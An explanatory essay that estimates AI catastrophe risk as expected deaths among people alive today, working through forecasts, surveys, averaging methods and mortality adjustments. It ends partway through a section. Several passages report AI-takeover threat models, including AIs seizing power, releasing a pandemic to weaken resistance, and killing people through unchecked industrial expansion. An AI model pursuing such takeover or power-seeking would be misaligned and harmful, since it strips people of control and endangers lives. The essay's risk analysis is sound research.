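# Estimating the Scale of AI Risk by Expected Deaths Among People Alive Today

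## What the estimate measures and why it leaves out future people

Expected deaths among people alive today is one measure of how large a problem artificial intelligence (AI) might be. An analyst calculates it by multiplying the probability of an AI catastrophe by the number of living people it would kill, leaving out people who might be born later. About 8.3 billion people are alive in late 2026, so a 1% chance of an event that kills everyone comes to 83 million expected deaths.

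Researchers usually have in mind a catastrophe in which AI systems plan and act more capably than people, pursue goals their developers did not intend, and keep anyone from switching them off. Estimates of its probability differ widely. The 1% is a round number that makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

### What "expected" means

An expected value is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner (2006) gave an example in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*. If a tsunami like the one in the Indian Ocean in 2004 strikes once a century on average and kills 250,000 people, such tsunamis kill an average of 2,500 people a year. There would be no such deaths in most years, but 2,500 is still the right number to compare with the yearly cost of a warning system.

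The 83 million works the same way. There is a 99% chance that the catastrophe does not happen and kills nobody, and a 1% chance that it kills 8.3 billion people:

(0.99 × 0) + (0.01 × 8.3 billion) = 83 million

The figure of 83 million deaths is an average, and neither outcome would kill that number of people. We can't observe this average over time, as we can with tsunami deaths, because humanity can die out only once. If a catastrophe might kill only some people, the analyst multiplies each possible death toll by its probability and adds up the results.

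Around the year 2000, physicists argued about whether it is reasonable to treat a small chance of killing everyone as if it were a large number of deaths. A new particle collider was about to start up at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, and some people feared that it could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. A group at the European laboratory CERN calculated that the risk over ten years was below 2 in 100 million, and called this bound safe. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Adrian Kent (2002) multiplied the bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. The leader of the CERN group called the multiplication "absurd".

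Kent agreed that the most likely number of deaths was zero, but he argued that a decision has to consider the size of a loss as well as its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a dollar is plainly better than the same chance of losing a million. He also relied on a standard assumption of risk analysis, that people are risk averse, meaning they prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss. If so, the gamble on the collider was at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain, and Kent thought no government would have approved an experiment on those terms.

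Kent's reasoning applies to AI with one difference. He used an upper bound on the collider's risk and stressed that the true risk might be exactly zero. A figure such as 1% for AI is someone's estimate of the risk itself, so the figure of 83 million expected deaths can be no more reliable than that estimate.

### Terms

Extinction means the death of every human being. Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, described it in the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) as the complete loss of the species, with no survivors and no recovery. Forecasters sometimes use a slightly looser definition. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, which draws on a forecasting tournament, sets the threshold at fewer than 5,000 people left alive, a negligible difference for a count of deaths.

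An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley give the philosopher Toby Ord's version of this definition and warn that it sets a high bar. A war that killed billions would not qualify if humanity recovered, even after many millennia. An event that left everyone alive could qualify if they permanently lost control of their future. The probability of existential catastrophe is therefore different from the probability that everyone dies.

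A life-year lost is a year that a person would have lived if they had not died early. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Gregory Lewis (2018) roughly estimated how many life-years would be lost if everyone died tomorrow. He assumed a population of 7.6 billion with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 years. Each person would then lose 32.5 years on average, for a total of about 247 billion life-years.

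Health statisticians use a broader unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Dying 30 years early counts as about 30 DALYs. Living for ten years with a condition rated half as bad as death counts as five.

A claim to "reduce the risk by 1%" is ambiguous. It could mean a cut of one percentage point, which would take a 10% risk to 9% and, with 8.3 billion people alive, prevent 83 million expected deaths. It could also mean a relative cut of 1%, which would take the same risk from 10% to 9.9% and prevent 8.3 million. If the risk started at 1%, the same relative cut would bring it to 0.99% and prevent 830,000.

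### Reasons for counting only the living

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and some philosophers think this is the main thing wrong with it. Beckstead, Singer and Wage hold that billions of painful deaths would be very bad, but that the absence of future generations would be far worse. In a crude calculation, Kent assumed that 10 billion people would live on Earth at any one time, each for 100 years, and that humanity would last another billion years. That gives 10^17 future lives, more than ten million times the number of people alive now. Much of the case for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today, rests on numbers like this, which are vastly larger than 83 million.

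One reason to leave future people out is moral. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, so failing to create a happy person harms nobody. Kent asked of lost future lives, "a cost to whom?" The opposing total view judges outcomes by their total wellbeing, so extra happy lives make the world better.

In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden restate a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. It compares no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody, and it shows how much depends on whether future people count. With today's population, going from no catastrophe to 99% dead means about 8.2 billion deaths, and going from 99% to 100% adds another 83 million. Someone who counts only the living must therefore think the first step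 is 99 times as bad as the second. Parfit gave equal weight to all generations and thought the second step was worse, because only the second rules out a recovery. Many people share his intuition. Leigh, too, finds it hard to believe that further lives worth living have no moral value.

Someone can also care about future people and still distrust estimates of how many there will be. Kent's figure of 10^17 is based on humanity having a reasonable chance of lasting as long as the Earth does, at about its present population and quality of life. Kent thought there were too many unknowns for any detailed analysis, and offered the figure only as a starting point for discussion. By contrast, the number of people alive today is known to within a few per cent.

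Another reason concerns public policy. Shulman and Thornley point out that if governments followed the longtermist argument, it would justify extreme sacrifices from people alive now for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (Baum 2015) collects evidence on how little weight people give to distant lives. In one survey, respondents discounted lives saved 100 years later at 8% a year, which makes one life saved today worth about 2,200 lives saved a century from now. Baum, who accepts the longtermist argument, acknowledges that none of the studies tested people's views of the far future directly. The studies also describe what people want, which does not settle what is right. Leigh objects that discounting lives at even 5% a year would make Christopher Columbus worth more than everyone now alive.

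Finally, some writers leave out future people because they want an argument with as few disputed premises as possible. On most moral views, the deaths of billions of living people would be terrible. A reader who also values future people can treat the 83 million as a minimum and add to it, if they expect future lives to be good on the whole. Someone with a person-affecting view would add nothing for unborn people.

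### People alive now and people who will exist anyway

Lewis distinguishes two forms of person-affecting view. In the narrower form, only people who exist now matter, while in the wider form, so do people who will exist whatever we do. Lewis's example is a bomb with a timer set for 1,000 years. Nobody alive today will be there when it goes off, so the deaths it causes don't matter on the narrower view, but they do on the wider one.

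The two views also give different answers about AI. If a catastrophe happens in 2100, counting only people alive in 2026 leaves out every victim younger than about 74. The wider view includes the younger victims but still ignores the children they would have had. Identifying the people it covers is also difficult. Any policy large enough to affect AI development will also affect who meets whom and when they have children, so as time goes on, fewer and fewer people can be said to exist "whatever we do."

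The figure of 83 million expected deaths counts only people alive at the time of the estimate, and it gives more weight to near-term dangers.

### Precedents and the dispute of 2022

Posner had applied this kind of reasoning to several threats in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) critical review of the book, explains how Posner estimated the cost of an asteroid strike that wiped out humanity. Posner counted 6 billion deaths, doubled the number to allow for future lives, and valued each life at $50,000, for a total of $600 trillion. The value per life was low because he reduced it a hundredfold for very improbable events, for reasons Parson found unpersuasive. As a result, a smaller and likelier asteroid, which would kill 1.5 billion people, came out five times as costly as extinction. Although the extinction estimate included future lives, Baum credits Posner with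 arguing that some precautions are justified even if only the current generation and the next one matter. Posner briefly considered superintelligent machines but set them aside because they would need decades of further scientific progress.

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing asteroid impacts large enough to cause extinction. He too treated the return on prevention as measurable, but he based that return on all future human lives.

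In 2022, members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, debated whether AI risk is important even without counting future people. Introductory courses in the movement often began with longtermism. Neel Nanda (2022), who worked on AI safety and did not consider himself a longtermist, argued in *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"* that this was a distraction ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He thought it was enough to believe that AI had at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, or that engineered or natural pathogens had at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%. He added that people can see why such risks matter without accepting a formal theory of expected value, since everyone already wants bridges and planes to be far safer than 99.9%.

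Two months later, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) made a similar case in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*. He wrote that AI might kill "you and everyone you know", and that this would worry people more than an argument about the year 30,000. He accepted that longtermists and people who care only about the present could sometimes make different choices. Suppose the choice is between lifting 1 billion people out of poverty for certain and removing a 1% chance of a war that kills 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is equivalent to averting 100 million deaths, and someone who cares only about the present should be indifferent. A longtermist would strongly prefer to remove the risk of war. Alexander doubted that choices like this come up much in practice.

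The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading advocate of longtermism, replied that any such agreement was fragile. If AI progress slowed and the danger receded, people who had joined because of the near-term risk would have no reason to carry on with other work for the long-term future. Others might decide that the benefits of AI to people alive now were worth the risk.

### Scale and priority

Commenters on Nanda's post raised a different concern. One wrote that it is not enough for a problem to be important, because there also has to be a good plan for making it better. The commenter added that some people in the field believe careless work on AI or pathogens would increase the danger.

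Expected deaths measure scale, which is how much harm a problem does or threatens. When effective altruists set priorities, they usually combine scale with tractability and neglectedness. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in effort would remove. Parson points out that if nothing can reduce the probability of a catastrophe, the right amount to spend on preventing it is zero, however terrible it would be. Neglectedness is how little effort is already going into the problem, which matters because the first people to work on a problem tend to find the easiest improvements.

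An invented example shows how much the other two can matter. Suppose a 1% risk of extinction, or 83 million expected deaths, would fall by a relative 1% if the world doubled its spending on the problem for one year. That would prevent 830,000 expected deaths. If the world currently spends $100 million a year, each death averted would cost about $120. If it spends $10 billion a year, each would cost about $12,000, although the scale is the same.

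The estimate raises two questions. The first is how it compares with the number of deaths from disease in the same population over the same period. The second is whether a large number of expected deaths among people alive today is enough to make AI safety a top priority, without considering future generations.

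## Matching the probability to an event and a death toll

A 1% risk means 83 million expected deaths only if the event kills everyone. Most published probabilities of an AI disaster refer to something broader, such as an existential catastrophe or an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes. Many or even all people might survive either one. The most common error in these estimates is to multiply such a probability by the number of people alive.

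To avoid the error, an analyst divides the probability among separate outcomes and gives each one its own death toll:

expected deaths = the sum, over all outcomes, of (probability × share of people killed × population)

Take an invented example. Someone thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. Within that 10%, they put 3% on extinction, 4% on a takeover that kills a quarter of the population and 3% on a takeover that kills almost nobody. With 8.3 billion people alive, the sum is:

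(0.03 × 1 × 8.3 billion) + (0.04 × 0.25 × 8.3 billion) + (0.03 × 0 × 8.3 billion) = 332 million

Extinction accounts for 249 million of these deaths and the deadlier takeover for 83 million. Treating the whole 10% as extinction would give 830 million, two and a half times as many. The takeover that kills almost nobody adds almost nothing to the total, though it might still be terrible in ways that a count of deaths doesn't measure.

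The outcomes must not overlap. For example, a forecast that AI will kill "more than 10% of people" already includes the cases in which it kills everyone, so adding a separate forecast of extinction would count those cases twice. The sum also assumes that everyone alive today will still be alive when the catastrophe happens, but in a later year some of them would already have died of other causes.

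### How many people a takeover might kill

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated what share of people would die if AIs acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. He guessed that, on average, about 50% of the people now alive would die, and that there would be about a 25% chance of extinction. He called the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

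Most of the deaths in Greenblatt's estimate come from industrial expansion. AIs with nobody to stop them might build so much that they boiled the oceans or took the Earth apart for materials, killing people as a by-product. But Greenblatt thought that keeping people alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and that the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a very slight motivation to spare people might therefore be enough.

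An AI could have that motivation because its training left it with some concern for people. It could also expect a reward from someone else who cares about them, such as an alien civilisation it meets later. Greenblatt included parties that the AI never meets, if each side can predict how the other would act in return. This speculative idea is called acausal trade. He put the chance of at least a slight motivation at 85%, and the chance that such a motivation would not be enough at 20%. The AI might be too impatient to accept any delay, several AIs might be racing each other, or an AI might never act on such a minor priority. That leaves a chance of about 70% that people survive the expansion for this reason (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68).

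Greenblatt also gave a 30% chance that the AIs would care about people much more than this, and some chance that they would not want to expand quickly. With those adjustments, he put the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15% and the average share of people killed at about 30%.

The takeover itself could also kill people. AIs that were not strong enough to be sure of winning might start a pandemic to weaken resistance, and failed attempts along the way could be deadly too. On the other hand, an AI might need human allies for a while and have reason to keep the death toll down. Greenblatt guessed that, if expansion did not cause extinction, the takeover would kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He thought it less likely that AIs would actively want people dead, and gave that a 4% chance of causing extinction. Altogether he got a 25% chance of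 extinction, and in the remaining cases about 35% of people die:

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) = 0.51

His definition of death is unusually wide. It includes altering someone's mind so drastically, without their consent, that they become a very different person, but it doesn't count people who agree to live on as digital copies.

One commenter on the notes accepted the argument's structure but gave no more than a 10–15% chance that the AIs would care about people even a little. In the commenter's view, developers who managed to instil real concern for humans would have got most of alignment right, so there would probably be no takeover. If everyone dies whenever the AIs don't care, the expected death toll is at least 85% of people.

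Greenblatt doubted that a disagreement like this should change many decisions, since losing control of the future would be very bad even if everyone lived. But it does change the estimate of deaths among people alive today. A 10% chance of takeover means 415 million expected deaths using Greenblatt's figure and at least 706 million using the reader's.

### Catastrophes that kill some people

Counting only extinction underestimates expected deaths. AI might help a terrorist group make a biological weapon, or a military AI system might start a war by mistake. Either could kill hundreds of millions of people without leading to extinction or an AI takeover.

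A 2022 forecasting tournament gives some idea of how much such events could add. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events over a few years, and 89 experts on various risks. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the superforecasters' median forecasts were a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of people within a five-year period by 2100, and a 0.38% chance that it would cause human extinction by then. The AI experts' medians were 12% and 3%.

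From these pairs of forecasts one can work out rough limits. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction comes to 32 million expected deaths. That leaves 1.75% for catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of people but not everyone. If each of these killed only a tenth, they would add 15 million deaths, for a total of about 46 million. If each killed nearly everyone, the total would be about 177 million. The same calculation for the AI experts gives between 324 million and 996 million. (Subtracting one median from another is not strictly valid, but it is good enough to show the range.)

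Estimates differ on how much of the risk comes from events that would kill at least a tenth of people but not everyone. Extinction made up about a fifth of the superforecasters' catastrophe risk and a quarter of the experts'. By contrast, Hadshar lists an older survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in which respondents gave a 5% chance to superintelligent AI killing a billion people and the same chance to it causing extinction. Those answers imply that an AI that killed a billion people would almost certainly kill everyone else too.

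The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, and its forecasts partly reflect doubts about whether advanced AI would arrive. When the organisers asked participants to assume it would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives more recent forecasts, from a survey of experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June 2026. It used the same threshold of 10% of people dying within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI matched or surpassed the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. To combine these forecasts, an analyst also needs a probability for each scenario. Giving the two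 equal chances, and ignoring everything in between, yields 6%, or at least 50 million expected deaths.

Events with lower thresholds can have high probabilities but involve very few deaths. The same experts gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Since the damage alone is enough to qualify, such an event could occur without killing anyone.

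### What published probabilities refer to

The best-known estimates from before 2025 are about humanity's future as a whole. In 2020, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 at 10%, but his figure includes outcomes in which nobody dies.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the problem into steps. He gave a 65% chance that AI systems able to plan and act strategically would be possible and affordable by 2070, and an 80% chance that people would have strong incentives to build them. He then put 40% on safe versions being much harder to build than versions that only seemed safe enough to use, and 65% on some of the systems in use seeking power in ways that did, say, more than $1 trillion of damage. The product of these probabilities is about 14%, but the damage need not include any deaths. Carlsmith's estimate for an existential catastrophe, by which he mainly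 meant people permanently losing power over their future, was about 5%. If such a catastrophe killed everyone alive, that would mean 415 million expected deaths. With Greenblatt's death toll for takeovers, it would be about 208 million.

The largest of these surveys was by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023, and randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about extinction. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the results:

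| What AI might cause | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as the first version, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Loss of control is only one way in which AI could cause such an outcome, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. It was higher, which suggests that the wording affected people's answers. None of the versions separates death from disempowerment, so we can't tell how many deaths the respondents had in mind. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions did not specify a mechanism. This is a serious problem for estimating deaths, because the number of people who die depends largely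 on the mechanism. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was still important to learn whether most AI researchers were concerned about existential risk.

Another common suspicion is that worried researchers were more likely to respond, since only 15% of those invited took part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace points out that the invitation did not mention risk, and that researchers who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much higher median, about 50%, for nearly the same question among the audience at a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI.

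In 2026, several prominent researchers gave estimates for extinction itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September that the chance of AI killing all humans was "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", as Fortune (2026) reported. If he is right, expected deaths exceed 830 million, with no need to correct for survivors. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

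Other statements from the same period are harder to match to an event and a death toll. Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks spoke of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", in a post reported in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", without specifying an event or a death toll. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports this estimate alongside a warning from Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board. Christiano expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without better alignment, and said that most people could then die, but he didn't give a number of deaths.

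The conditions attached to an estimate matter as much as its definitions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two much higher estimates. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. An analyst who thinks there is a 50% chance that at least one of these will happen would have to halve Williams's figure, then add any risk that would remain even with regulation or a slowdown.

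Group surveys in 2026 covered broader events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm within five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The University of Queensland's (2026) account of the study also counts the global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A survey by the Institute for Security and Technology used a threshold of 10 million deaths, and 40% of respondents thought such a catastrophe at least 5% likely. A 5% chance of exactly 10 million deaths equals 500,000 expected deaths.

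*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered Grace's question. The models learned from human writing, quite possibly including reports of the earlier surveys, so their answers add only weak evidence to what people had already said.

Several of these estimates come to about 10%, but the number of deaths they require ranges from none to everyone:

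| Source of the 10% | Event | Fewest expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 ("greater than 10 percent") | Everyone dies within a decade | 830 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100, given rapid AI progress | 83 million |
| Ord, 2020 | Humanity permanently loses its potential by 2120 | 0 |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for each of 18 risks | Over 1 million deaths, or over $100 billion lost, within five years | 0 |

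Once an analyst has chosen a probability and a death toll to go with it, the rest is multiplication:

| Probability of the event | Kills everyone | Kills half | Kills a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 830,000 | 415,000 | 83,000 |
| 0.1% | 8.3 million | 4.15 million | 830,000 |
| 1% | 83 million | 41.5 million | 8.3 million |
| 10% | 830 million | 415 million | 83 million |

### Combining forecasts that disagree

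An analyst faced with such a wide range may want to combine several forecasts into one, but the result depends heavily on the method. Suppose three forecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.01%, 1% and 30%. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is 10.3%, which gives about 860 million expected deaths. The geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.67%, or about 56 million. The median is 1%, or 83 million.

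The arithmetic mean follows from the rules of probability if the analyst thinks each forecaster has a one-in-three chance of having the right number. The death toll it implies is also the average of the three separate death tolls, which are 830,000, 83 million and 2.49 billion. But nearly all of the mean comes from the highest forecast. If the most sceptical forecaster lowered their probability of extinction a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 0.0001%, the mean would still be 10.3%.

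After this change, the geometric mean would fall to 0.14%, or 12 million deaths. People who prefer it treat forecasts as rough estimates of the same quantity, each of which may be several times too high or too low. But one overconfident sceptic can lower the result a lot, and a single forecast of zero makes it zero. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Vasco Grilo (2024) found that 7 of 163 participants in the 2022 tournament had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero.

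Forecasters often take the geometric mean of the odds instead of the probabilities. In the example, this gives 0.75%, or 62 million deaths. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) reported a geometric mean of 2.6% for the danger from accidents with biological or chemical agents, based on members' forecasts of 10%, 2% and 0.8%. An ordinary average would have been 4.3%. The gap was small because the forecasts were fairly close together.

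The choice between median and mean matters more in the survey by Grace and colleagues. Answers to the first version of the question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. If every case were extinction, the median would give 415 million expected deaths and the mean would give 1.34 billion.

No method of averaging can make up for a lack of evidence. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these numbers may be just guesses, and that a government acting on them owes the public an explanation of where they came from. Grace accepts that her respondents' forecasts are probably not very reliable. But she argues that any decision to hurry or restrain a technology already relies on a guess about its effects, and that guesses from many informed people are often better than an unstated guess by whoever is in charge.

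### Extrapolating from past death tolls

Another approach starts from past disasters. Wars and epidemics become rarer as their death tolls rise, often roughly following a power law. Under a power law, a death toll at least k times larger is k^α times less likely, where the exponent α is estimated from the historical record. For battle deaths in wars, fitted values of α average about 1.6, so a war at least ten times as deadly is about 40 times less likely.

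Applying this to AI gives a very low risk of extinction. Suppose there is a 1% chance this century of an AI disaster that kills at least 10 million people. The world population is 830 times larger than that, so the probability of a disaster that kills everyone is lower by a factor of 830^1.6, or about 47,000. The probability of extinction is then about 1 in 4.7 million, which contributes about 1,800 expected deaths. Expected deaths across all tolls from 10 million upwards come to about 260,000, nearly all from disasters that leave most people alive.

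The method is incompatible with the higher estimates of the chance of extinction. If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the same power law would put the chance of it killing at least a tenth of people at about 400%, which is impossible. People who use the method also say that the largest death tolls tend to be rarer than a power law predicts, since a death toll can't exceed the population. If so, even the estimate of 1 in 4.7 million is too high.

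The main reply is that a new technology has no such record. Past wars and accidents did not involve an opponent more capable than all of humanity. If a superintelligent AI could overcome any resistance, it might kill everyone or spare everyone, with little in between, and the frequency of medium-sized disasters would be almost no help in estimating the likelihood of the largest one. Even someone 99% sure that the power law applies would also get a much higher answer if they gave the remaining 1% to a theory on which extinction has a 10% probability. The overall risk would then be at least 0.1%, or 8.3 million expected deaths. A defender of the power law can object that this result depends almost entirely on the 1% and the 10%, and that no historical record supports either number.

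In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff looked for a wider set of precedents for AI that surpasses people in general. Extrapolating from the worst AI incidents so far, he estimated a chance of about 0.07% that AI would kill 8 billion people within fifty years, but he called the fit tenuous and poor. He also looked at how often a newly dominant species, such as humans, drives others extinct. His figures ranged from zero to 67%, with an arithmetic mean of 6.7% and a geometric mean of 0.5%.

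Freitas-Groff also used inventions that people had feared might be disastrous as a precedent. None of them has caused human extinction, but that does not make the risk zero. He used a standard statistical rule that, after n inventions without an extinction, puts the chance that the next one causes extinction at 0.5/(n + 1). That chance is 0.6% after 80 such inventions and 6% after seven. The result depends on which inventions seem threatening enough to count, and on a starting assumption that can't be tested with this evidence.

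His precedents gave a probability of extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, or 830,000 to 1.4 billion expected deaths. The average share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control was much higher, at roughly 16–26%.

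## Adjusting for timing and for who is still alive

Many forecasts of AI risk cover the rest of the century, but most of the 8.3 billion people alive in 2026 will die of other causes before 2100. The UN's main projection is that 9.6 billion people will be alive in 2050 (Population Institute, 2025). About 3.25 billion of them will be under 25, and so born after 2025, according to *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024). If everyone died in 2050, only about 6.35 billion of the dead would have been alive in 2025. By 2100, only about 1 billion of today's people will still be alive.

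Multiplying a risk for the whole century by 8.3 billion therefore overestimates deaths among people alive today. It overestimates lost life-years even more, because those still alive when a late catastrophe happens will be older and have fewer years left to live.

### The corrected formulas

To correct the estimate, an analyst divides the risk by year and multiplies each year's share by the number of today's people who would still be alive:

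expected deaths = the sum, over all years, of (risk that year × today's people still alive then)

For life-years, each term also includes the average time those people would otherwise have left:

expected life-years lost = the sum, over all years, of (risk that year × today's people still alive then × their average remaining life expectancy)

Here "risk that year" is the probability, judged from today, that the catastrophe happens in that year, so the yearly figures must add up to the total risk. Some forecasters instead give the chance of a catastrophe in a year if none has happened before. A constant 1% chance of that kind gives a total risk of 9.6% over ten years and about 52% by 2100, whereas adding up the yearly chances would give 10% and 74%.

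Both formulas assume that the catastrophe kills everyone. If it would kill half of people at every age, both results halve.

### Remaining life expectancy

People alive today have an average of about 45 years left. Subtracting their average age, about 34, from world life expectancy at birth, 73.8 years, gives about 40 years, which is too low.

The subtraction underestimates how long people have left because life expectancy at birth includes people who die in childhood or early adulthood, and anyone who has reached 30 has already avoided those deaths. According to the statistics site GeoRank, a 30-year-old can expect to live another 48 years at current death rates, four more than the subtraction gives. The error is more obvious for an 80-year-old, who can expect another 8.5 years, while subtracting 80 from 73.8 gives about minus six.

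Statisticians avoid this problem by calculating life expectancy separately for each age. The CDC, the US public health agency, defines life expectancy at a given age as the average number of years remaining to people who have reached that age. To find the average for the whole population, an analyst multiplies the figure for each age by the number of people of that age, adds the results and divides by the total population.

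For the world in 2026, this gives about 372 billion remaining life-years, or 45 per person. The subtraction would miss about 44 billion of them. (Lewis's estimate of 32.5 years per person used the same subtraction, with a higher average age.)

### The same 10% risk, early and late

Suppose there is a 10% risk that AI kills everyone. That risk could be spread evenly over the next ten years, at one percentage point a year, or spread evenly over the years until 2100.

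The number of people in each five-year age group comes from Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026), and their chances of survival come from GeoRank. Both use the UN Population Division's 2024 projections, which are still its latest. For example, 605 million people are aged 35 to 39. At current death rates, about 81% of them will live another 30 years, so about 490 million will still be alive in 2056. Repeating this for every age group gives the number of people alive today who will still be alive in each decade.

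Over the next ten years, an average of 7.97 billion of them will be alive, with an average of 41.6 years left. If the whole risk falls in that period, the result is:

0.10 × 7.97 billion = 797 million expected deaths

797 million × 41.6 years = 33 billion expected life-years lost

If the risk is the same every year until 2100, each full decade has a risk of about 1.35%:

| Period | Today's people still alive, on average | Average years left | Expected deaths | Expected life-years lost |
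|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2036 | 7.97 billion | 42 | 108 million | 4.5 billion |
| 2036–2046 | 7.21 billion | 35 | 97 million | 3.5 billion |
| 2046–2056 | 6.31 billion | 30 | 85 million | 2.5 billion |
| 2056–2066 | 5.28 billion | 25 | 71 million | 1.8 billion |
| 2066–2076 | 4.17 billion | 20 | 56 million | 1.1 billion |
| 2076–2086 | 3.03 billion | 15 | 41 million | 0.6 billion |
| 2086–2096 | 1.93 billion | 11 | 26 million | 0.3 billion |
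| 2096–2100 | 1.22 billion | 9 | 7 million | 0.1 billion |
| Total | | | about 490 million | about 14 billion |

Without the adjustment, both cases would come to 830 million expected deaths and 37 billion life-years lost. The adjustment lowers expected deaths by only 4% for the early risk, but by about 40% for the evenly spread risk, where it also lowers life-years lost by about 60%.

The same correction applies to forecasts of other sizes. The superforecasters' median forecast of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 came to 32 million expected deaths before any adjustment. It comes to about 19 million after adjustment if the risk is the same every year.

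Current deaths can be used to roughly check whether a table like this is plausible. About 64 million people die each year. At 60 to 80 million a year, 1.8 to 2.4 billion would die in thirty years, about a quarter of today's population. The example has a somewhat larger loss, 30% by 2056, because today's people become more likely to die as they age. Some tables on internet forums show far larger losses. For half of today's people to die by 2056, deaths among them would have to average about 138 million a year, more than twice the current number of deaths worldwide.

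The UN projects that 6.35 billion people will be aged 25 or over in 2050, about 77% of the number alive in 2025. This is another check on the method in the example, which leaves 76% alive after 25 years.

The example assumes that death rates at each age stay as they are now. If they fall, perhaps because of AI's contributions to medicine, more of the people alive today will survive into later decades, and they will have more years left to live. The example also uses one set of survival rates for the whole world. Many of the world's children live in Africa, where life expectancy at birth is about 65, so the example probably overestimates how many of them will live into old age.

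These corrections apply only to a count of people alive now. Someone who holds the wider person-affecting view also counts people who will exist anyway, so they would include all 9.6 billion victims of a catastrophe in 2050. On that view, a later catastrophe could kill more people who count, because the population is still growing.

### Forecasts of early advanced AI

How much the adjustment matters depends on when the danger arrives, and some forecasters now expect it very soon. The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers. The update also gave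 a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

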